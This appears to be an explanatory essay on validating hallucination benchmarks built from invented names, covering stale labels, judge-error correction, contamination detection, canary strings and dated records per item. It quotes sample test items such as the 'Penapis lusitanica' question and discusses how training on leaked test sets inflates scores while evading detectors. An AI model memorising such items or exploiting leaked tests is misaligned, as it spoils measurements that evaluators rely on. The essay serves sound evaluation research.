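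The tester could also ignore the 2,000 unchecked items and score the model only on the 475 names confirmed as invented. At a true rate of 5%, the standard error would be 1.0 points, so the correction adds no precision. At a true rate of 40%, the correction is better, with a standard error of 1.3 points against 2.2 for the confirmed names alone. For a model that rarely hallucinates, a few hundred checked names give about as precise a score as thousands of unchecked ones.

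*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for a judge model's mistakes with the algebra epidemiologists have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. On a test with invented names, let *r* be the share of answers the judge labels as descriptions, *q*₁ the chance that it correctly labels a description, and *q*₀ the chance that it correctly labels an abstention. The corrected rate of descriptions is (*r* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1). Lee and colleagues also find that correcting a judge's verdicts gives a more precise estimate than using human labels alone only under some conditions.

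Applying the formula to the HalluLens results can produce an impossible score. The judge agreed with people on about 95% of responses, so a tester might set both *q*₀ and *q*₁ to 0.95. But Llama 3.1 405B scored only 2.28% on the names that language models had made up, which the formula would "correct" to −3%. The judge must have wrongly flagged this model's responses less often than the overall figure suggests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's accuracy can differ between the models it grades, so correcting them all with the same figures can bias a comparison between them. The problem gets worse as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 gets smaller, because the formula divides by it.

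### Recalculating the PhantomBench scores

Jung and Gonen more simply deleted suspect items and rescored the models. They did this for eight models, four types of question and two groups of names, which gives 64 rates. These rates changed by an average of 0.34 points when they removed the names that a search-enabled model flagged as existing, and by an average of 0.36 points when they removed the names with a reworded version in Dolma.

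Jung and Gonen started with 2,260 names. Their first check left 2,006, because they removed 104 names and, according to a footnote, also dropped 150 for which the search-enabled model returned an error or an empty answer. Their second check removed 156 of the original 2,260 names, leaving 2,104.

They also looked for responses in which a model had replaced the invented name with a similar one without saying so. In 327 of the responses counted as hallucinations, the replacement was a similarly spelled name that occurs in Dolma. Counting all 327 as abstentions would lower the overall hallucination rate by 0.45 points on average. That is an upper limit, because some replacements named a different concept. Of the 50 they inspected, 25 named the same concept, 20 named a different one and five were unclear.

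These checks are less reassuring for models with low scores. A change of a third of a point makes no practical difference for a model that explains 40% of invented terms, but it is more than a tenth of the score for a model near 3%. Jung and Gonen point out that every change was smaller than the margin of error of the rate concerned. However, at a rate of 3% on 1,060 terms, that margin is about one point, so bad labels could account for nearly a third of the score and still fall within it.

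The small changes mean that either the models had not read about most of the flagged things, or some of the flagged names were not real. Removing a share *f* of the items lowers the rate by *f*(*a* − *r*)/(1 − *f*), where *a* is the rate on the removed items and *r* is the overall rate. If we leave out the 150 names without an answer, a change of 0.34 points means that the models described the flagged names at a rate only about seven points from their overall rate. The gap would have been much larger for the models with low rates if they had known these things well.

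A larger model with a later cutoff might know more of the flagged names. If it had a true rate of 3% and described 90% of them correctly, it would score 7%. The checks on these eight models can't rule that out for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Using models' answers to find stale items

A tester can't investigate 62,411 names by hand, but can use the pattern of models' answers to help decide which to check first. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses item discrimination, which is the correlation, across models, between the score on one item and the total score on all the others. A good item has a clearly positive value, because models that do well on the rest of the test also tend to get it right. One question in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, had a value of 0.84. Others had values near zero or below, and some models that did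 well elsewhere did worse on them.

A stale item can have negative discrimination. Suppose five models abstain on 95%, 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the other names. If the two best models have read about a new festival and describe it, while the other three abstain, the item's discrimination is −0.85. That would be a good reason to search for the festival again.

This works only if the models that abstain well also know the most. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) justifies looking for negative correlations by assuming that a single underlying ability explains all the scores. That assumption is doubtful for invented names, because a model can be knowledgeable without being cautious. In HalluLens, GPT-4o knew far more than Llama 3.1 8B but also accepted more invented names. If the most knowledgeable models are also the least cautious, they will describe a stale item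 along with many invented ones, and the stale item's discrimination will look normal.

The method also needs many models. Only six answered all the questions in PhantomBench, which is too few for a useful correlation. With dozens of models, a tester could use low correlations to choose which names to investigate, but should not delete an item on that evidence alone.

### Comparing published names with fresh ones

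To find out whether leaked names have changed a score, a tester can compare the published names with fresh ones from the same generator. They need two models, one trained before publication and one trained after, both with web search turned off. Suppose the hallucination rates are:

| | Published names | Fresh names |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 40% | 40% |
| Later model | 20% | 32% |

The later model appears to have improved by 20 points on the published names, but it improved by only eight points on names it can't have read. Exposure to the published names accounts for the other 12. Under the memorisation formula, 20% = (1 − *c*) × 32%, so the later model would have memorised about 37.5% of the published names as fakes.

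With 1,000 names in each of the four cells, the standard error of a single rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000), or between 1.3 and 1.5 points here. The estimate of 12 points combines all four rates, so its standard error is

√[(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.68)/1,000] ≈ 2.9 points.

The effect of exposure is therefore probably between 6 and 18 points. This range assumes that the four rates are independent, but both models answer the same names. If they tend to fail on the same ones, the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller. A test of this size would often miss a small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect at similar rates, the tester would need about 7,500 names per cell.

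The comparison assumes that the published and fresh names are equally hard. The earlier model's equal scores support this in the example, and when Bang and colleagues regenerated their names, models kept a consistent ranking. But if the generator relies on a commercial language model, the company may have changed or withdrawn it by the time the tester needs fresh names. Research on detecting training data shows how a poor comparison can mislead. One well-known test used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as text a model had seen, and pages from after 2023 as text it had not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench* that a simple program using only the words on each page, and not the model, identified 94.7% of the older pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

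It's safer to make all the names at once and toss a coin for each to decide whether to publish it or hold it back. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used this design with documents in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final part of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and tossed a coin to decide which document from each of 7,814 similar pairs went into the training data. Among pairs that were new to the model and used once, the model's probability rose more for the inserted document than for the other one in 85% of cases. If a tester does the same with names, chance alone determines which names leak, so a later difference between the published and held-back names is much easier to interpret.

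The tester should also search for both the published and the fresh names again on the same day, and remove any that now have real uses. The published names may have had years to become stale, while the tester will have just searched for the fresh ones. If the later model describes stale items, its rate on the published names would rise and hide some of the effect of memorisation.

For the comparison to be valid, the fresh names also have to stay secret until the test, and the question wording and the judge should stay the same throughout. A company may keep the questions it receives and use them in training, so a name may no longer be fresh once somebody has sent it to a commercial model.

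Even a sound comparison measures only what the later model learned about particular names. If the model also learned to recognise questions in this style, its rate would fall on both groups, and the eight-point improvement would include that drop. Banaei and colleagues found a similar effect: after training on many scientific papers, their model assigned higher probabilities to similar papers it had not been trained on. This general effect was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper. The estimate of 12 points is also a net figure, because exposure can raise the rate on some names while lowering it on others.

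If the company has withdrawn the earlier model, as often happens with old commercial models, the tester can compare only the later model's rates on the two groups. This gives the same 12 points with a smaller standard error (1.9), but the tester can't confirm from the results that the groups were equally hard to begin with.

### Can statistical tests detect a leaked name?

Researchers have developed many tests for whether a model was trained on a given text. Most use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, which should be higher if the text was in its training data. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a text from the training data gets a higher score than a text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

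These tests perform poorly on single texts. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared text that partly trained models had already processed with text scheduled for later in training. The training data was in random order, so the two groups were alike. Six detection methods, tested on five models, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes a method that takes much more computation because it trains many extra models for comparison, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

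Names are harder to detect than passages because they contain so few tokens. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest to testing this. It inserted made-up sequences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. The best method reached an AUC of 0.748 for a 100-token sequence repeated 1,000 times, but only 0.557 for a 25-token sequence repeated as often. Invented names are usually even shorter, and few will appear 1,000 times. The methods might work better on larger models, which remember more, but there is no good evidence yet that any method can detect a bare name.

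Adding context may help a little. When the researchers also gave the model the 100 tokens before the 25-token sequence, the AUC rose to 0.603. A tester could similarly check a whole sentence from the paper that published a name. A positive result would show that the model had probably read the paper, but not that it had learned anything about the name.

Some methods don't transfer to names. *PaCoST* (2024) compares a model's confidence on each original question with its confidence on a reworded version that has the same answer. If the model is consistently more confident on the originals, it has probably seen them. A tester can reword the question "What is Penapis lusitanica?", but changing the name would create a different item. Both versions would therefore contain the leaked name, and the comparison could detect only familiarity with the wording around it.

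Testing a whole list is more promising. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the items. If a list is in random order, a model that has never seen it is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the published order, then does the same for many random shuffles of the list. If the published order has a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles, the chance of such a result without exposure is 1 in 100.

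Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, some repeated more often than others. They detected every set that appeared ten or more times, but none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, their detection method began to work reliably at about four copies. They used sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions, so a list of 62,411 names would provide plenty of items, though each would be much shorter.

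The method works only if the published names are in random order. If a list groups all the festivals together, a model may assign that order a higher probability simply because similar names belong together. Oren and colleagues therefore advise test makers to shuffle their data before publishing it and to say that they did. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. It detects exposure only if the model was trained on the list in its published order, so it would miss names that reached the model through news stories. It also doesn't show whether exposure changed any answers.

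Failing to detect contamination is particularly weak evidence that a reasoning model has not seen the test questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions with worked answers and then tried ten detection methods. The best method had an average AUC of 0.89 at first, but the methods generally became less accurate after further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. When the researchers contaminated a reasoning model only at the end of its training, nearly all the methods did no better than guessing, even though the model's test scores had risen sharply. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had not seen, so the seen and unseen questions were hard to tell apart.

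Traces of training can still be detected after later stages if the comparison is good enough. Banaei and colleagues put their model through OLMo's full post-training, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average difference between inserted and held-back documents remained. They measured this by comparing the model with a second one trained the same way but without the inserted documents. Even with this comparison, they caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. But a test on 13 pairs of documents had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted group. The inserted documents averaged thousands of tokens, so names, which are much shorter, would need many more pairs.

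For bare names, comparing published and fresh items is the better choice because it needs only the model's answers and measures how much exposure changed the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that detection methods can find past contamination but can't guarantee that a test will stay clean. It recommends recording what leaked, what access the tester had, how they estimated false alarms and how much time passed between the test's release and the model's training cutoff. A tester who finds no difference between published and fresh names will still have to repeat the comparison for the next model.

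## Validation methods that last

Testers can avoid some of these repeated comparisons by preventing leaks and stale labels. The table compares five defences. Some keep the label "does not exist" accurate, and others keep the names away from the models.

| Defence | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names for every run | Memorising the old names | Collisions, and training on the same recipe | Each run uses different questions |
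| A private list | Leaks through publication | Stale labels, and leaks when testers send names to a company's model | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| A canary string | Accidental training on the test's files | Names copied without the string | Very little |
| A closed register | Collisions and stale labels | Leaks | Few subjects have one |
| An invented world in the prompt | Answers that go out of date | Leaks, if the same world stays in use | It mainly tests reading and reasoning |

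### Private lists and canary strings

Training on published test questions can raise a model's scores a lot. In a study of reasoning models, Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary worked examples and another on a similar number of examples that included six whole tests, each repeated three times. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the first. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics, so the effect may differ in size for tests built on invented names, but the risk is the same.

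Keeping the invented names secret also hides mistakes. Anyone who knows some pharmacology can object to "levamisole dermatitis" because Jung and Gonen published it. If the list had been private, the term might have stayed in the test for years.

A *canary string* is a long random identifier that test makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included such a file. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with a canary in every task. But *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method works only if developers know about the string and respond to it, and that it can't stop a developer who wants to inflate a score.

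Canaries protect invented names less well than they protect long questions, because people quote the names elsewhere. A journalist who writes about "Penapis lusitanica" won't copy the canary. Filters that compare training text with the test can also miss short items. Some developers have looked for runs of 13 matching words, and the HalluLens question about Storyhouse has only 12. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) adds that rewording or translating a test easily gets it past standard filters. A canary is still worth including, since it takes almost no effort to add and careful developers will exclude text that contains it.

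### Registers that settle the question

A closed register is a complete list of things of some kind, because nothing of that kind exists until it is listed. The Python Package Index is one, and the official lists of bacterial names come close. A program can check every test item against such a register on the day of the test, so an outdated label need never affect a score. The species database that Bang and colleagues used for animals is not closed, because it collects names that biologists have published elsewhere.

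Registers limit what a tester can ask about. A test that covered only bacteria and software packages would show little about how models handle invented festivals or legal terms. A register also can't prevent leaks, so the tester would still need fresh or private names.

### Invented worlds

A tester can also avoid claims about the real world. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a fictional community. It builds family trees, assigns friendships at random, and gives everyone a name, a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then uses templates to write a short article about each person, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." Grammar rules produce questions such as "Who is the nephew of David's friend?", and a logic program works out all the correct answers from the stored facts. The model being tested is given only the articles to work from.

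The question is about the David in the articles, so it doesn't matter that thousands of real people share his name. Later events can't make the answer wrong either. The program makes a world of 100 people in about a second and one of a million people in under four hours.

Worlds written by experts are richer but take far longer to produce. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 500 sets of material, some of them fictional, such as the legal system of an imaginary country. Each set and its tasks took about 20 hours, so the whole collection took roughly 10,000. Without the material, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. A tester could repeat this check with each new model, and a clear rise in the score would suggest that the material had leaked.

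Even a test set in a world with unique names needs to be checked, once it is public, for whether models can answer without the accompanying texts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) uses a universe of 8,780 named solar systems, guilds and creatures to make sure that models answer from the text in front of them. Later models could learn that universe in training. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites MuSiQue, a 2021 test meant to contain only questions that models couldn't answer without the accompanying texts. Llama 3.3 70B has since scored over 26% without them, though MuSiQue is about real things, so the model may have learned the facts elsewhere.

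Gu and colleagues' method produces two versions of the same documents, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions measures how much the model's score rises because of facts it learned in training. The method can also assign new names to the same facts, so an old version with invented names is easy to replace.

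These worlds mostly test whether a model can find and combine information. They don't test whether it notices that a name is unfamiliar, because the articles explain who everyone is. A tester could add that by asking about somebody who isn't in the world. Since the program has a full list of inhabitants, "no such person" is certainly the right answer. FaithEval, a test that Bang and colleagues include in HalluLens, has similar questions whose answers are missing from the supplied text. They report that models often gave confident but wrong answers to these questions. However, passing shows only that a model can check a text for missing information, which is easier than recognising the limits of what it learned in training.

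### How stable are scores when the names change?

Regenerating names is useful only if the new names are about as hard as the old ones. Bang and colleagues generated their questions three times. For the short questions based on Wikipedia, the hallucination rate had an average standard deviation of 1.01 percentage points across the three runs. Models attempted about 3,400 of the 5,000 questions in a typical run, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The three sets therefore seem to have been almost equally hard.

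For invented names, the spread between runs appears only in a chart, with small error bars, and the models' rankings and trends reportedly stayed consistent. This is good evidence for the order of models whose scores are far apart, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral 7B, but it can't guarantee the order of models with close scores. Each run had 650 names made up by language models, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B were only 2.2 points apart and could easily swap places in a single run.

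Similar scores also depend on keeping the same mix of names. Bang and colleagues grouped cities and countries by how often books mention them. According to the paper's appendix, models accepted invented businesses and events most often in places of middling prominence. A new list with more of these places would look harder even if the names were invented in the same way. The three runs also belong to one study, so they don't show whether a list made years later would give the same scores.

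New names can't stop a developer from training on questions from the same generator. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on about 55,000 questions from a PhantomWiki world, then tested them in a new world of the same size with different people and facts. The models did as well there as in the world they had trained on, so changing the names did not remove the benefit of training.

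Much of that benefit was real skill. Qwen2.5 7B's average score across six tests based mainly on Wikipedia rose from 25.5 to 48.4 out of 100. But in a version that added conditions about hobbies and other attributes, the models learned to copy a rare attribute into a single search that found the right article, instead of breaking the question into steps. This shortcut hurt their performance on real questions. A model trained on invented-name questions could likewise learn a trick that works only for one recipe, so the tester also needs names from a recipe that the developer hasn't seen.

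### Making fresh tests reproducible

Using new names for each test makes results harder to reproduce. If one team reports a hallucination rate of 12% and another gets 15% for the same model three months later, the second set of names may have been harder or the company may have changed the model. Bang and colleagues recognise this problem, but one of their name generators is GPT-4o, a commercial model. Relying on such a model is risky. TruthfulQA's original judge was a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available, and researchers now rarely use that scoring method.

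A rule-based generator is easier to preserve. Gong and colleagues publish theirs, and each *seed*, a number that determines the generator's random choices, produces a different world. Anyone with the generator and the seed can recreate the test, so testers who want to keep a test private should publish the generator but keep the seed secret until they retire the test.

In the meantime, a cryptographic fingerprint can prove that the list hasn't changed. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The tester could use it as follows:

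1. Put the names and labels in a file, together with a long random string.
2. Publish the generator and the file's fingerprint, with the date.
3. Test the models and publish their scores.
4. Publish the whole file when the list retires, so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint and rescore the models' saved answers.

The random string protects against someone guessing the seed. Suppose a tester makes a world of 100 people and picks a seed between one and a million. At about a second per world, somebody could make all million worlds in 11 days and see which one matches the fingerprint. If the file also contained a secret random string, they would have to guess that too.

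A matching fingerprint shows that the tester finalized the list before publishing the scores, but not that the labels are true or that the names never leaked. If the tester also publishes a fingerprint for each item, made with its own random string, they can reveal one disputed name without giving away the others.

To compare scores from different lists, the tester can run the same few open models on each. An open model's downloaded weights don't change, so it can't learn new names between tests. If one of these models scores 40% on one list and 43% on the next, the lists probably differ in difficulty by about three points for that model, provided both are long enough to rule out chance. Using several models would show whether the difference holds in general.

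### A dated record for each item

None of these methods shows whether a real bookshop has opened under an invented name since the last search. To track such changes, testers could keep dated evidence for each name, as dictionary-makers do for each entry. Parts of the procedure proposed below are common practice, but nobody seems to have tested all of it.

1. State whether the item claims that nobody has written the string, that it has no meaning, or that it has no referent.
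2. List the sources searched, with their versions and the dates they cover.
3. List the spellings and other variants tried.
4. Save each hit with its date, and classify it as a use or a mention.
5. Replace "does not exist" with "unattested in these sources up to this date".
6. Set a date for the next check.

Saving the passages themselves matters because web pages disappear. In its criteria for inclusion, Wiktionary asks contributors who cite an online source to link to an archived copy. Contributors must also produce evidence when somebody challenges an entry. A tester could accept challenges in the same way, and a saved passage would settle many of them quickly.

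*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measures which people, AI systems and other entities a model treats as real. The researchers searched the web for each of their made-up names and found no matching entity. A record of the date, search engine and spellings would let someone repeat the search in 2028.

The study also removed five of its 156 candidates because the model misjudged whether they were real. Four of the five were made up. Removing them makes sense for a study that needs clear examples of what a model believes, but a hallucination test would lose the names that fool models. Testers should drop a name when there is evidence that people use it, never because of how a model answers.

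Here is a record for "Penapis lusitanica", filled in with what is known about it in December 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." |
| Origin | HalluLens, by swapping words between real species names; paper dated 25 April 2025 |
| Claim | Referent: no animal species has this name |
| Sources searched | Integrated Taxonomic Information System, 2024 copy; the web, December 2026 |
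| Variants tried | The exact name |
| Variants still to try | Penapis lusitanicus, Penapis lusitanicum, P. lusitanica |
| Uses found | None |
| Mentions found | The HalluLens paper, as an example of a test question |
| Nearest real name | Periphragella lusitanica, a sponge |
| Label | Mentioned only; no use found in these sources up to December 2026 |
| Suitable for | Models trained before 25 April 2025, without web search |
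| Next check | December 2028, after trying the missing variants now |

Filling in the record reveals two gaps. A Latin adjective in a species name changes its ending to match the genus, so an exact search could miss "lusitanicus" or "lusitanicum". The date of the original database check is also unclear, because the HalluLens paper's reference to the database has an unfilled placeholder for the retrieval date. A tester making an item today could easily avoid both problems.

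For a new item on a private list, the label would simply be "unattested", followed by the sources and the date.

### When to search again

Labels in ordinary tests go out of date too. Bang and colleagues cite a TruthfulQA answer that says recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the test came out. FreshQA, a test of current knowledge, sorts its 600 questions by how often their answers change and updates the set weekly. This takes continuing effort, and a similar project, RealTimeQA, stopped its regular updates in December 2023.

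Invented names probably need less frequent checks. If a share *g* of the items becomes attested each year, the share that is stale after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *g*)ᵗ.

If 0.5% of the still-valid names go stale each year (*g* = 0.5%), about 1% of all the names (1 − 0.995²) will be stale after two years. When these shares are small, testers can estimate the number of years between checks by dividing the largest stale share they will accept by *g*.

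| Share attested each year | Time until 0.5% are stale | Time until 1% are stale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1.5% | 4 months | 8 months |

The highest rate in the table is the earlier upper estimate for PhantomBench. How many stale items a tester can accept depends on the models' scores, because bad labels distort low scores most. By the earlier formula, if 1% of the items are stale and a model describes 90% of them, a true rate of 5% rises by 0.85 points, but a rate of 40% rises by 0.5 points. Any names that were already in use when the tester first searched would add to this error.

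Natural-looking names need more frequent checks than clumsy ones. Suppose a list has 5,000 of each, and 0.9% of the natural names and 0.1% of the clumsy ones come into use each year. Checking every name every two years takes 5,000 searches a year and leaves an average of 0.5% of the labels stale at any time. The same number of searches leaves the fewest stale labels if each group's checking interval is proportional to 1/√*g*, where *g* is the share of the group that comes into use each year. The tester would then check the natural names every 16 months and the clumsy ones every four years, which lowers the average to 0.4%.

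The value of 0.5% is only an assumption, and nobody seems to have published a measured rate. To estimate it, a tester can search again for names from an old list. Suppose they take a random 2,000 names from a list that is three years old and find that 42 now have real uses. They then look for the earliest use of each. If 12 of the names were in use before the original search, those were collisions that the first search missed. The other 30 came into use later, so the rate is

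30/(2,000 × 3) = 0.5% a year.

The uncertainty is fairly large. A count of 30 is consistent with an annual rate between about 0.34% and 0.71%, so 1% of the items would be stale after 1.4 to 3 years. If the search found no new uses, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/6,000, or 0.05% a year.

The second search will also miss some names. The tester can measure what share it misses by mixing in 100 real names that came into use during the same three years, such as those of new festivals and products. If the search finds 80 of them, dividing the estimate by 0.8 raises it from 0.5% to about 0.6% a year. The 100 names should be as obscure as the uses the tester expects to find, because a search will almost always find a famous festival.

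### Objections to keeping records

Checking PhantomBench's 62,411 items once by hand would take about 2,080 hours at two minutes a name. A program can do the searching, so that people need to read only the hits. If 5% of the names had hits and each took five minutes to read, the work would fall to about 260 hours. A tester could also use fewer names. A random 2,000 would take 67 hours to check by hand and would give a hallucination rate with a standard error of at most 1.1 points. A smaller set with good labels is probably a better use of time than a huge one that nobody can maintain.

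Searching the web for an invented name can leak it, because the company that runs the search engine may also train language models. When Jung and Gonen checked their items with Google's Gemini, they gave the names to the developer of several of the models they tested. A tester can reduce the risk by first searching downloaded corpora and registers, which doesn't send the names to anyone. They can also mix rare real names into their queries, so that a log of the queries doesn't show which names are invented.

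It's safer still to search the web for the names only after the models have answered, because a leak from the search then can't affect that run. The tester can remove any names that turn out to be real and recalculate the scores. So that the models' answers don't influence which names are removed, the tester should set the rules for removal in advance, and whoever reads the search results shouldn't see the answers. The names would be less useful for testing later models, so this method suits lists that the tester plans to replace.

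Small languages are harder, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence if few texts are online. In the earlier example, where the search found 90% of the names in use, a natural-looking name with no hits had a 4% chance of being in use. If a search in a small language found only 30% of the names in use, that chance would be 23%. Carefully recording that search wouldn't make the label much more reliable.

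Wiktionary's exception for such languages partly solves this. A tester could search the sources its contributors have approved, ask several speakers about each name, and drop any name that has even one credible mention. The record should carry a warning like the one Wiktionary puts on entries with few citations, and the tester should report scores for these languages separately. Closed registers can also help, because official bacterial names and package names are the same in every language. A tester can ask about an invented bacterium in Welsh and still check its name against the international list.

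Finally, a tester who makes new names for each run still needs to keep records. If they search for the names the same day, the labels have almost no time to go stale, so they don't need to schedule another check. But the new names can still match things that already exist, so the tester needs to record the sources and variants searched. The models' scores also remain in use after the names are replaced. If somebody later finds that a name was real all along, the tester can correct the old scores only if they kept the names and the models' answers. Old lists are also the only way to measure how quickly invented names come into use, so the tester should store every list with its search date.
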